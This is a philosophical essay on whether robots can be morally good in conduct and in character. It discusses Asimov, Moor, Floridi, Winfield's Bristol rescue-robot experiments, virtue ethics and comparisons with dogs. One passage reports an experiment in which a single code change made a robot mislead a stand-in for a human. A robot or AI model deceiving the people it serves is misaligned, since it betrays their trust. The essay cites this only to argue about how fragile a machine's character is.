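In Isaac Asimov's short story "Evidence" (1946), opponents of Stephen Byerley, a lawyer running for mayor, accuse him of being a robot. Robots in Asimov's fiction obey three laws. They may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. They must obey human orders, unless this would break the first law, and they must protect themselves, unless this would break either of the others. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, explains that if Byerley breaks a law, he is human. If he keeps all three, he could be a robot, or he "may simply be a very good man" (quoted in LitCharts' guide to the story), since decent people also avoid hurting others, respect proper authority and look after themselves.

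Byerley wins the voters over by punching a heckler, which no robot could do to a human being. As Asimov Reviews recounts, Calvin later realises that the heckler may have been another robot. (It is an odd sort of vindication, since the one thing that persuades people he is human is the one bad thing they see him do.)

Calvin's point is only that a robot and a very good man would behave alike, though LitCharts takes her reasoning to imply that any robot is the equal of a very good man. A robot Byerley and a human Byerley would have the same moral goodness of conduct, but that doesn't settle whether either has moral goodness of character. Suppose two men never hit anyone, one because he cares about people and the other because he is afraid of prison. They behave the same way, but only the first could have moral goodness of character.

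### Does "man" come with a standard?

Geach's account requires the word "man" to supply the standard for "a good man". R. M. Hare, one of the Oxford philosophers Geach was attacking, replied in 1957 that the word supplies no such standard. Hare called "knife" a functional word, because nobody can fully explain its meaning without mentioning what knives are for. Anyone who knows that knives are for cutting already knows roughly what makes one good. "Man" isn't a functional word, since a visitor from another planet could learn to pick out every human being on Earth with no idea which of them were good.

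Hare thought that "good" is mainly a word for commending things, and that the standard for a "good man" comes from what the speaker is prepared to commend. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagined a missionary among cannibals. Both sides have a word for commending people, but the missionary applies his to the meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply theirs to bold people who collect a lot of scalps. Hare took this to be a disagreement about who is good. If the standard were part of what "good man" means, they would only be using words differently and would have nothing to argue about.

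Geach argued that a standard for human conduct would matter to everyone because nobody can avoid choosing how to act. By contrast, telling someone which knives are good influences her only if she is choosing a knife. This seems right, but it leaves open what the standard is and how it could come from the meaning of "man". Aristotle's claim that human beings have a function would fill the gap, if it is true. Hare is probably right about the word, but facts about human life may still make some ways of acting good, even if those facts aren't part of the word's meaning.

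Geach's approach is awkward for robots because the standard that comes with "robot vacuum" is for cleaning floors, and kindness to cats isn't obviously part of it. On Hare's approach, nothing in the word "robot" stops an owner from morally commending her vacuum when it stops for the cat. But the purpose of commending is to guide choices, and praising the vacuum won't affect what it does. Her remark can guide people who design, buy or program vacuums, so it may be better as advice to them.

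### Four kinds of ethical agent

A machine can be ethically significant without being much like a good person. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the philosopher James Moor, distinguishes several ways this can happen.

Moor's weakest category is the *ethical impact agent*, which is anything whose actions do people good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys that reduced the need to exploit children in Qatar's camel races. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. A cash machine is designed to pay out the right amount, and a warning device in an aeroplane is designed to alert the pilot when the ground is near. Moor called this "a kind of built-in virtue", and his example of a built-in vice was a computer that a virus has set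 up to send spam. Any robot vacuum that could trip someone up is an ethical impact agent, and it is also an implicit ethical agent if it has a sensor that stops it before it hits a sleeping cat.

An *explicit ethical agent* can recognise ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor thought such machines were still futuristic, so he took his examples from fiction, including Asimov's robots. He also imagined a robot that would decide whom to help first after a hurricane. *Full ethical agents* make judgments like these and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, the capacity for thoughts about something. Normal adult humans are the obvious example.

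Some real machines already came close to being explicit ethical agents. Susan and Michael Anderson, two founders of machine ethics, worked with Chris Armen on MedEthEx (2006), a program that advised on what to do when a patient refuses treatment. The program derived a principle from cases that people had already judged. Under this principle, health workers should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either do her some harm or deprive her of a great deal of benefit. The Andersons put a related system on a small humanoid robot, which decided when to remind a patient about her medicine and when to report that she hadn't taken it. These systems weigh one principle against another, but only on this sort of question.

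Moor wanted robots to act *from* ethical principles and not merely in accordance with them, a distinction that goes back to Kant. Kant's example was a shopkeeper who does his duty by charging children a fair price, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. A cash machine never overcharges anyone either, but it has no motive, not even a selfish one.

Moor thought a robot could act from a principle without consciousness or free will. A chess computer has neither, but it plays well because it receives the right information about the game and processes it properly. People may need free will to resist temptation, but a robot could be "more like angels than we are" because engineers could build it so that it is never tempted.

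Moor's comparison with chess does not fully support his argument. Good chess consists entirely of good moves, whether the player loves the game or is bored by it. Good conduct may well be like this, but people also care why someone acted. A hospital patient who enjoyed a friend's visit may feel differently about it after learning that he came only to impress her sister. If moral goodness includes character, a machine that always acts rightly could still lack part of it.

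Moor also suggested a way to test a robot's competence, which was to ask it to justify its decisions. If its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, this would be evidence that it was competent in that area. Language models can now attempt something like this. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than the advice in "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column. But a persuasive justification need not be the reason why a machine did what it did. A talking vacuum might give a moving account of its concern for the cat when it had really stopped because its bumper touched something. (People invent reasons afterwards too, so this problem isn't peculiar to machines.)

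### Morality without a mind

A moral agent is a being whose acts people can judge right or wrong as its own. Philosophers have usually assumed that a moral agent must have a mind, but Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that it doesn't need one.

Floridi and Sanders's account depends on a "level of abstraction", roughly the set of features that an observer chooses to look at. At a given level, something is an agent if it is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (what happens to it can alter the rules by which it changes state). An agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They treated morality as a threshold on the features that the observer can see. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and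 evil if any of them violates it.

The owner of a robot vacuum that learns the layout of her home sees it react to the furniture, set off by itself and get better at avoiding the table legs, so to her it is plausibly an agent. An engineer who reads the code may find a fixed program that updates a map. At the engineer's level of abstraction, the rules never change, so the vacuum isn't adaptable and isn't an agent. Both descriptions are accurate. If the threshold is that the vacuum must never press against an animal with more than five newtons of force, then at the owner's level it is good if it always stays within that limit and evil if it exceeds it once.

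Floridi and Sanders separated evil from blame. They held that a machine can be morally accountable for harm, because it is the source of it, without being responsible in the sense that would make it deserve punishment. The sensible response is to modify the machine, disconnect it or, for software, delete it.

This account of conduct has some appeal because people can check whether a machine has kept to a threshold without first settling whether it has a mind. But the threshold is stricter than anything we apply to people, who can tell an occasional lie without becoming evil. It could also be too lenient, since a vacuum set to be so cautious that it hardly leaves its charger would still keep to the threshold about animals. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, and most of the moral thinking goes into that choice.

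Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller objected in 2008 that levels of abstraction can't establish that a computer is a moral agent, because there is no hidden fact about whether it is one. People have to decide whether to call computers moral agents, and Johnson and Miller worried that doing so distances the machines from the people responsible for them. For example, an owner who considers only where her robot vacuum goes overlooks the people who wrote its software.

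### A robot that rescues other robots

Few machine ethics experiments have used physical robots, and the best known took place in Bristol. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings so that it could predict the results of its actions before performing them. Every half-second, a simulator on a nearby laptop tested about thirty possible moves, projecting each one ten seconds ahead.

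They explained the idea with an example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. Each of the robot's four possible moves gets one danger score for the robot and another for the person. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's next move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
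| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If only its own safety counted, the robot would go left or stand still. Under the rule that Winfield and his colleagues added, if every move is equally safe for the person, the robot takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the move least dangerous for the person. Here it would go right and bump into her, keeping her out of the hole.

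Under this rule, the smallest reduction in danger to the person outweighs any danger to the robot. Suppose one move had a danger score of 0 for the robot and 4 for the person, and another had 10 for the robot and 3 for the person. The robot would choose the second and drive into the hole to make her bump slightly softer. That may be acceptable for a cheap robot, but a human who lived by the same rule would be either saintly or foolish, and her friends would probably object.

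In the experiment, the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software, and a second robot, H, stood in for the person. H could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, and drove straight towards it. In every run, the ethical robot, A, left its route and cut in front of H. This set off H's collision avoidance, which turned H away from the hole, and A then continued to its destination. Winfield and his colleagues don't report how many runs there were.

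They then added a third robot, H2, so that two stand-ins were heading for the hole at about the same time. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post about the work. A rescued one robot in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 (42%), it rescued neither, even though there was time to save one. A would start towards one robot, detect that the other was in danger, and change course. This "dithering" used up the time. Its successes depended partly on luck, because no two runs began in exactly the same way. If A happened to detect one robot's danger first, it could reach that robot before the other distracted it.

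The team could have added a rule for breaking ties. They left it out, partly because they thought that ethicists and not engineers should choose such a rule. This is scrupulous, but perhaps too scrupulous. Tossing a coin and sticking to the result would probably have saved more robots, and it is hard to imagine many ethicists preferring a policy that often saves neither. (Asimov's later robots make a random choice when the alternatives are equally bad.)

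The experiment shows that a robot can act on predictions about another's safety and interrupt its own task to do so. If H had been a person, A would have done the right thing, so this is a modest case of moral goodness of conduct. The experiment is weaker evidence of what would happen with real people, who don't travel in straight lines and may not swerve when a robot cuts across their path. A also never had to recognise that something was dangerous or that someone was there, because its programmers told it where the hole was and an external tracking system supplied the other robots' positions.

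In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield classified the robot A as an explicit ethical agent because it simulates the consequences of its actions and applies rules to them. He also called it an "ethical zombie", because it can't choose to behave differently or justify what it did. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told him that the robot could be said to attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action, which almost every moral theory takes into account. Her description seems about right. Winfield's classification is generous by Moor's standard, since A can deal with only one kind of situation, and it often failed when the needs of two robots conflicted.

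The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey doubts that such robots should be called ethical. She points out that the programmers effectively determined A's choices, and suggests that A is more like Moor's cash machine than an explicit ethical agent. In her view, work on problems like keeping someone from falling into a hole is about safety, whereas moral competence is needed when the right decision is unclear and depends on understanding people, as when a robot teacher has to decide which behaviour to punish. She also warns that calling these machines "ethical" may encourage people to use them for decisions they aren't fit to make, and to forget who is responsible for the results.

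The warning is sensible, but an act can be morally right even when the decision is easy. Someone who pulls a toddler out of a pond faces no dilemma, but her act is still right as well as safe. Sharkey's argument works better against the claim that A is morally *competent*, because easy cases are poor evidence of competence, and the two-robot trial came closest to being a hard case.

Keith Miller and two colleagues give another reason for withholding the word "ethical". They think ethical decision-making requires some openness to self-doubt. A keeps no record of its decisions and can't revise how it makes them, so after fourteen failures it was as likely to dither as at the start.

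Winfield has answered the complaint that A was only following its program. According to Elektor Magazine, he said that being programmed to behave ethically doesn't stop a robot from being ethical. The difference, he said, is that people can choose whether to behave ethically and his robots can't. This is a good reply if the question is about conduct, since a robot's action still counts as a rescue when a program caused it.

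It is less convincing as a defence of the robot's character. In a later experiment, Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst used a robot that watched a stand-in for a human choose between two responses. If the stand-in headed for the wrong one, the robot waved its arms to point out the right one. They then changed a single line of code to make the robot compete with the stand-in, and changed it again to make the robot mislead the stand-in. People's characters can also change, sometimes suddenly after a brain injury. But a person's kindness is usually connected to her memories, her friendships and what she notices, and it would take more than one change to turn all of that into malice.

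### Acting for the right reasons

Two years before her paper with Miller, Johnson made her own case in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She began with a common philosophical account of action, in which a person acts when an internal state, such as a desire together with a belief, causes her to move her body, and the movement has some effect. The action matters morally when the effect helps or harms someone. A robot can do nearly all of this, since its internal states cause its movements and its movements can hurt people. But Johnson argued that it has no intention to act, because its internal states aren't mental states and it isn't free in the way that people are.

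Johnson held that computers, unlike rocks, are not morally neutral, because people build their intentions into the things they make. One of her examples was a landmine, which explodes when the people who designed and laid it are far away. They are still responsible, and would be even if the mine were sophisticated enough to assess its surroundings before exploding. Johnson argued that we should evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together. If a robot vacuum stops for a cat, some of the credit goes to whoever decided that it needed a sensor, and perhaps some to the owner who paid extra for it.

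People also get their values from others, such as parents and teachers, and Patrick Hew's 2014 version of the argument allows for this. He held that an artificial agent can deserve praise only if its rules, and the means by which it acquires rules, don't come *entirely* from human beings outside it. A child's first rules come from other people, but unlike Robot A, she can later reject them. A robot that learns is a harder case, but Hew thought it would fail too, because someone else supplied its learning procedure. It isn't clear that this is fair. The child didn't choose the brain she used to learn to criticise her parents, and if that doesn't count against her, Hew needs some further reason why a learning procedure supplied by someone else counts against a robot.

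Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser concentrated on motives in their paper on autonomous weapons, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, partly because they needn't protect themselves and have no emotions to cloud their judgment. Purves and his co-authors asked whether something would still be wrong if a weapon made every decision correctly. They imagined a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. When his country fights a just war against an army drawn from that group, he enlists and kills only people whom the laws of war allow him to kill. His conduct is faultless, but most of us would be uneasy about having him in the army.

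An autonomous weapon doesn't act out of hatred or for other wrong reasons, but Purves and his co-authors argued that it doesn't act for the right reasons either. It is like a soldier who kills the correct people and feels nothing about it. They saw this as a moral objection to such weapons, though one that other considerations, such as saving many lives, might outweigh.

The objection that robots don't act for the right reasons seems to depend heavily on the task. We expect right reasons from a friend, a judge, or someone who decides whether to kill, but we don't seem to expect them from everything that keeps us safe. Nobody thinks less of a smoke alarm because it doesn't worry about the family it protects, and a robot vacuum that stops for a cat without caring about it is still satisfactory.

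A robot might have reasons in a more modest sense. A changed course because H was in danger, and would otherwise have stayed on its route. Moor would let us explain this by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because this helps us predict it. We could then say that A wanted to save H. But the explanation shouldn't go beyond what A can distinguish. A's program didn't distinguish a stand-in for a human being from any other moving object its programmers might have told it to protect. If they had given H's label to a moving trolley, A would have rescued the trolley. This is a reason to deny that A acted out of concern for a person, even if it doesn't matter whether robots are conscious.

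### Could a robot have virtues?

The ethicist Amy DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, argues that a robot could become a genuine moral agent. It would need a body, so that its decisions have physical effects, and the ability to learn, so that it makes better decisions over time. It would also need empathy, meaning the ability to recognise what others need and value. For example, it should know the difference between a toddler and a magazine rack before rushing in to help. Finally, it would need a "teleology toward the good", so that it aims at what is good rather than producing it by accident. DeBaets doesn't require a soul, complete freedom, great intelligence or a human kind of consciousness.

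Robot A meets some of these conditions. It has a body, and its designers built it to prevent harm. Winfield and his colleagues say its ability to predict H's movements is arguably a very simple theory of mind, which is part of what DeBaets means by empathy. But A doesn't learn. DeBaets also writes that a machine that only follows rules, and breaks down when they conflict, "is not a moral agent at all". She expected that artificial moral agents might sometimes get stuck reprocessing their priorities and fail to act, which is close to what A did when it had two robots to save.

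DeBaets's account is weakest on the aim at the good. She says that a moral agent must be designed to be moral and must also *desire* to be, but her discussion of robots is mostly about design. Johnson could agree that engineers can build a robot that aims at the good, and add that the aim is the engineers' own. Empathy raises a similar difficulty. DeBaets describes a robot that detects stress in someone's voice and responds to it. She acknowledges that people will ask whether such empathy is real, and answers that we needn't find consciousness in a machine to regard it as an empathetic moral agent. That is reasonable if we are judging how the robot treats people, but the soldier who feels nothing is a problem again if we are judging its character, because he too could learn to detect distress and respond correctly.

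In *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?* (2022), Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argued, by contrast, that a robot with an AI system can behave virtuously without being virtuous. Drawing on Aristotle, they held that a virtuous person performs the right actions, with the right feelings, and in the right way. They concluded that robots with AI systems meet none of these requirements.

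Constantinescu and Crisp's claim that robots don't perform right actions sounds too strong, since a robot that hands an elderly man the correct pills has surely done something right. But action in Aristotle's full sense involves deliberation and choice. If they mean action in that sense, then requiring right action already requires much of what separates character from conduct. Someone can accept that the robot didn't act in this sense and still say that handing over the pills was the right thing to do. Constantinescu and Crisp leave room for this when they allow that robots can behave virtuously.

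The requirement to have the right feelings is harder for a robot to meet. Aristotle thought that a person who is pained by giving, rather than glad to give, isn't yet generous. Even the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who argues that morality doesn't need empathy, thinks that moral judgment and motivation need emotions. Moor suggested that a database of human needs might make up for a robot's lack of emotion. Such a database might well improve the robot's conduct, but it wouldn't make the robot glad to help.

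Feelings also complicate Moor's idea that robots could be like angels. Aristotle distinguished a self-controlled person, who wants an extra drink but refuses it, from a virtuous person, who doesn't want it. A robot without temptations resembles the virtuous person in having nothing to resist, but the virtuous person wants something better instead, and the robot may not want anything. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, the Andersons accept that their ethical machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible, and they regard this as an advantage. They don't want machines that can act unethically, and they want the people who designed and built the machines to be blamed for any bad behaviour. For a machine that looks after patients, this seems a better aim than virtue.

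Acting "in the right way" includes acting from a firm and settled character. A robot may be steadier than most people, because it doesn't get tired, take offence or make exceptions for itself, but its steadiness lasts only as long as its software works properly. A robot vacuum may stop for the cat every day for three years, then run over the cat's tail the morning after a faulty update. The owner would treat this as a fault to report to the manufacturer, not as a change in the vacuum's character.

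## Is a good robot like a good dog?

Dogs are a tempting model for robots, which fit awkwardly with both machines and people. Dogs act on their own and learn from us, and we praise and scold them without asking them to justify themselves. If a dog that had ignored the cat for three years bit it one morning, the owner might scold the dog or take it to the vet. She wouldn't blame a manufacturing fault, as she might with a machine, or expect an apology, as she might from a person.

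"Good dog" can mean different things. A vet who calls a puppy a good, sound dog means that it is a healthy specimen. A shepherd who calls Meg a good dog means that she works sheep well. An owner who says "Good dog!" when her dog finally drops the slipper is praising what it just did, and she may still think it hopeless in general.

### Healthy specimens

The vet is judging what the philosopher Philippa Foot called natural goodness. According to Schwartz's *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation* (2017), Foot thought that only living organisms, their parts and what they do can have this kind of goodness. She built on the work of her student Michael Thompson, who argued that we can't describe an organism as alive without some idea of its species, or "life form". In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson gives the example of cell division, which is reproduction in a bacterium but only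 growth and self-maintenance in a condor.

We describe a life form in sentences like "Cats have four legs", which Thompson calls natural-history judgments. Some of these judgments could be true even if most members of the species didn't fit them, so they aren't statistics. A cat with three legs has a natural defect, but the judgment about cats is still true. An unusual animal is defective only if what makes it unusual interferes with living as its species lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) mentions Foot's example of a blue tit without the blue patch on its head, which gets on with its life as well as any other blue tit.

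Hansson seems to disagree. He says that a farmer may have a good cow, but that a hedgehog is neither good nor bad, because nobody has developed a standard for hedgehogs. He adds that people would soon develop one if they started eating hedgehog meat. Foot could reply that a hedgehog that can't roll into a ball is defective whether or not anyone wants to eat it. They can both be right, because Hansson is thinking of standards that come from human purposes and Foot of one that comes from the hedgehog's way of life. Both sorts apply to a cow, so a farmer may call her good because she gives plenty of milk even though a vet finds that she is lame. Only standards that come from human purposes seem to apply to a robot vacuum.

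On Thompson's account, an animal is eating only if it takes in something that normally nourishes its kind and draws nourishment from it. A robot vacuum returning to its dock when its battery runs low looks a little like an animal feeding, which might suggest that the vacuum has a life form too. But while electricity lets the vacuum clean again, the vacuum doesn't use it to grow or to replace a worn brush.

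A defender could answer that we can write a natural history of the robot vacuum. "It returns to its dock when its battery is low" has the right grammar, and it remains true when one machine gets stuck under the sofa, though we would call that machine defective. But the sentence is true only because engineers designed the model that way. If they left the feature out of the next model, a machine that had to be carried to its dock would not be defective.

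There is another difference. Micah Lott argues in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that what makes a living thing good as a member of its kind, what is good *for* it, and its own good can't be separated. A hawk with keen eyes is to that extent a good hawk, and hunting with them is part of a hawk's living well. A good robot vacuum cleans gritty floors every day, which wears it out. If anything were good for the vacuum itself, it would probably be staying in the box. (Salmon wear themselves out too, and die after spawning. But spawning produces more salmon, whereas cleaning produces a clean floor for somebody else.)

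Sheepdogs have lives of their own even though breeders have shaped them for centuries, so human involvement isn't what keeps a robot from having one. A machine that found its own energy, repaired itself and copied itself might have a life form. Even the first such machine could have one, because Thompson's idea doesn't depend on a species' history. But Thompson also thinks there could be a species whose members reason only about how to get what they want. Ignoring someone else's pain wouldn't be a defect in such a creature, as it is in a human being. A self-copying robot could therefore be an excellent example of its kind and still be dangerous to everyone else.

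### Sharing the credit for a guide dog

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins uses guide dogs to question the usual view that the credit or blame for what a tool does belongs to the people who use or design it. Sullins is willing to call dogs a technology because humans have bred and trained them for human purposes for thousands of years. Yet when a guide dog leads a blind woman safely through traffic, people praise the dog as well as the trainer's skill and sacrifice.

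He gives two reasons for thinking the dog deserves it. The one he considers less controversial is that something that performs its function well has the same moral value as the actions it helps people perform. The other is that dogs have wants and a welfare of their own, and enough autonomy to have moral rights and perhaps a few "meagre" responsibilities.

The argument from function applies directly to robots, but it also applies to white canes. A blind woman may greatly value the cane that helps her cross the road, but nobody thinks the cane deserves any praise. Something can have value because of what it makes possible without having any merit. The argument from wants and welfare explains why we praise the dog and not the cane, but it applies to a robot only if the robot has wants and a welfare. Sullins admits that no robot of his day or the near future is as "cognitively robust" as a guide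 dog, though he still thinks some robots are more like the dog than like a hammer.

Sullins's main argument for giving a robot a share of the praise or blame is that its programmers are only partly responsible for what it does, much as parents are only partly responsible for their children's decisions. The robot could then be responsible for the rest, but some of the rest may belong to other people or to no one. Suppose a robot vacuum learns a clever route around the cat's bed that its programmers never foresaw. They can't take all the credit, but some of the success may be due to luck, or to the owner, who moved the bed. Sullins gives robots only a small share in the cases that worry him most, policing and war. He says we should treat those robots rather like guard dogs, so that most of the praise or blame belongs to the people who own and operate them.

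Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, accepts that the guide dog deserves some of the credit but denies that a robot could. She argues that a trainer works with the nature a dog already has, whereas people make a robot's nature from the start. She answers the objection that training and selective breeding are a kind of programming by arguing that they still need an animal to work on. Like Hew, she makes no exception for robots that learn, because people design the learning too.

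Some of her evidence weakens her argument. She argues that dogs' nature doesn't come from us because dogs of the same breed behave alike even in different homes, but people created the breeds. She also answers the objection that natural selection "designed" the dog. She says that being designed removes responsibility only if the designer can be shown to have had intentions, and that nobody has shown this about the origin of dogs. On that view, whether a guide dog deserves praise would depend on whether God exists, which would be strange.

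The dog's own effort seems a better reason to give it credit. Its trainer has taught it to wait at the kerb by giving it things it likes, but it may still smell a dropped sandwich and want to pull towards it, so it has to pay attention and hold back. Engineers can also train a robot with "rewards", but these are numbers that its software adjusts itself to increase, and there is no obvious reason to think the robot enjoys them or gives anything up to get them.

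### The case against comparing robots with animals

Deborah Johnson, who also argued against calling computers moral agents, thinks the comparison is misleading. In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, she and Verdicchio (2018) accept that robots and animals have some things in common. ViSmedia's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, a summary from Johnson's research group, lists their "otherness", our ability to train them, our tendency to become attached to them, and their capacity to help or harm us. But animals can suffer and robots can't, so Johnson and Verdicchio think we can't infer a robot's moral status from an animal's.

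The philosopher John Danaher defended the comparison in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. He complains that Johnson and Verdicchio mostly assert that robots can't suffer. He thinks behaviour is the best evidence we have of feelings in both animals and robots, because nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly. In his view, if a robot consistently behaved like a sentient animal, we would have no good reason to treat it differently. He doesn't claim that any existing robot behaves this way.

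In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, Smids (2020) argues against letting behaviour decide the matter. One difficulty is that we often know why a robot behaves as it does. If a designer made a toy dog whimper so children would feel sorry for it, the whimper is poor evidence of pain, even if it sounds exactly like a puppy's.

The two sides also disagree about who should pay when a robot does damage. The owner of a horse that bolts through a market is usually liable, and some lawyers and roboticists would treat the owners of robots similarly. Johnson and Verdicchio agree that people should be liable for robots, but their reason is that robots are manufactured products that can be unpredictable, not that they resemble horses. An owner trains an animal that already exists, they say, while manufacturers create the robot and know how its circuits work. Danaher doubts that anyone fully understands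 a machine that teams have assembled from other people's hardware and software. He also doesn't think that knowledge is enough to make someone responsible. For example, biologists have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but nobody holds them responsible for what the worms do.

Danaher's most interesting reply concerns control. The Spanish neuroscientist José Delgado once put electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio transmitter to stop it as it charged at him. We could make dogs safer in the same way, but we don't require owners to do it, and Danaher suspects this is mainly because it would be cruel. How much control we expect people to have over a creature therefore depends partly on its moral status. Danaher rightly counts this as a useful lesson from the comparison, but it also gives Johnson and Verdicchio some support. We put up with some wildness in a good dog because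 controlling it more tightly would be bad for the dog. If robots have no welfare, we don't have that reason to put up with a robot vacuum that drives out of the front door.

Johnson and Verdicchio also consider the worry that people who are cruel to robots will become cruel to one another. They doubt the evidence for the parallel claim about animals, and note that many farmers and abattoir workers treat people well. In any case, designers could build robots that show no signs of suffering, but nobody can redesign animals so that they don't suffer. Danaher agrees that the comparison with animals isn't needed here, though he expects that some designers will want robots that appear to suffer.

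These arguments concern what we owe to robots and who is responsible for them. We can still compare a robot guide with a guide dog as guides. If the robot gets a blind woman across the road as safely as the dog does, and with less fuss, it is at least as good at that part of the job.

### "Good dog!"

When an owner praises her dog for sitting, she might be praising a virtue, noting that the dog does its job, or just expressing relief. Foot's essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978) helps to distinguish these, although it is about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that a virtue is a disposition of the will that generally does some good and corrects a tendency that would otherwise cause trouble. A dog's obedience comes fairly close. An obedient dog holds back when it would like to chase a squirrel, and this may save it from a car. A robot vacuum that stops on command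 had no wish to keep going, so its obedience had no such tendency to correct.

Obedience isn't always admirable, even in a dog. We wouldn't admire a dog's obedience if it attacked a child on command. Foot made a similar point about courage when she denied that a fearless murderer shows it, because courage has to serve good ends. Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse an order to go forward when a car is coming, which they call "intelligent disobedience". A good guide dog therefore knows when to disobey, and the same would be true of a good robot guide.

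For most robots, obedience is better understood as part of their function. A robot vacuum that ignores its stop button is a worse vacuum, just as a sheepdog that ignores the whistle is a worse sheepdog. With pets, obedience is partly a matter of convenience, and robots have some obvious advantages there. Sparrow (2002) notes in *The March of the Robot Dogs* that robot pets don't foul the house, eat the roast or scratch the children, and that their owners can switch them off and go on holiday.

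Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, doesn't think that convenience makes robot dogs better pets. The needs of real animals are part of what involves us with them, and we tell fond stories about their bad behavior, such as the time Rex ate the sugar figures off Aunt Julia's wedding cake. A manufacturer could give a robot dog an adjustable level of "naughtiness", but that would make it less convenient. It would also be an odd sort of naughtiness, because the robot would be doing what someone had set it to do.

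Saying "Good dog!" also trains the dog, which likes the attention and is more likely to sit next time. Praise can change what some robots do too, even if it doesn't please them. AIBO, the robot dog that Sony was selling when Sparrow wrote, could learn and unlearn certain behaviours depending on how its owner treated it.

### Kind but not responsible

Some dogs seem to do more than obey. A dog may lie down beside a crying child without being told to, and its owner may call it good much as she would call a person good. Philosophers have often objected that a dog can't be responsible for what it does. Mark Rowlands, in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), argues that they have confused two questions, because an animal can act for a moral reason without being responsible for doing so. He calls such an animal a moral subject but not a moral agent.

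On Rowlands' view, the reason comes from an emotion. If the dog is distressed by the child's unhappiness and wants it to stop, the dog is acting out of a simple form of compassion. It doesn't need the concept of compassion, or to know that comforting people is right. It isn't responsible for what it does, because it can't ask whether it ought to act on its motives.

In a particular case, the dog may only want the noise to stop, but a dog that only wanted quiet could go into another room. A deeper objection is that a creature that can't examine its motives is controlled by them, so they aren't really its reasons. Rowlands answers that examining a motive doesn't automatically give a person control over it, because the thoughts involved in examining it may be just as far outside their control. This is a good answer, but it makes it less clear why human beings *are* responsible.

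On Rowlands's view, a robot could be a moral subject in this sense if another creature's distress could actually upset it. Floridi and Sanders also separated morality from responsibility, but unlike Rowlands, they did so without requiring a mind. Rowlands doesn't require a moral subject to be able to question its own rules, so the Bristol robot that cut in front of others to keep them out of a hole isn't ruled out on that ground, but it shows no sign of concern. Similarly, a robot vacuum's stopping when its bumper touches the cat is no reason to think the cat's distress could upset it.

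Sparrow goes further than Rowlands in thinking that animals have virtues and vices. He argues that calling dogs loyal is more than an analogy with people, because a dog's loyalty is one of our standard examples of loyalty. He denies that robots can be loyal, brave or honest. But in a footnote he doubts that anything could be a moral agent without being responsible, and says that moral virtues are meant to guide agents who can be held responsible. This is hard to reconcile with his view that dogs can be brave, unless dogs are responsible too. Rowlands' position would let him include dogs and still exclude robots, because dogs have feelings.

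### Do robot pets depend on a false belief?

Sparrow mainly criticized the idea that robot pets could be companions for lonely old people. Sony had advertised AIBO as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". It could display six emotions, including sadness and surprise, and it "grew up" through several stages depending on how much its owner played with it. People had bought about 90,000 AIBOs, though Sparrow suspected most buyers just wanted a clever toy.

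Sparrow objects to robot companions, though not to toys. He argues that companionship is valuable because someone else shares our experiences, and a robot has no experiences to share. To love a robot dog as we love a real one, we would have to believe that it loved us back, and this belief would be false. Sparrow thinks we have a weak duty to ourselves to see the world as it is. Designers do something worse if they intend or foresee that people will deceive themselves in this way. He asks us to imagine connecting our bedridden grandparents to a machine that makes them believe they are going to balls and skiing. They might be delighted, but few of us would think we had treated them well.

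The obvious reply is that owners know they have bought a robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes Genie Boutchia of Plymouth, Massachusetts, who felt guilty because her robot dog Lila was getting less playtime than her other two pets. When a buyer arrived with $850, she felt even guiltier and refused to sell, though she seems to have known that Lila was a robot.

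Sparrow anticipated this. He says that people who know the pet is a robot and still love it as they would a real dog must subconsciously hold a mistaken belief. But people cry over characters in novels without believing, even subconsciously, that the characters exist. We can respond emotionally to how something looks and moves even when we know it isn't alive, and a theory that counts every such feeling as proof of a hidden belief would be very hard to test. Boutchia's guilt may have been misplaced, since Lila couldn't mind being left alone, but it doesn't show that Boutchia was deluded.

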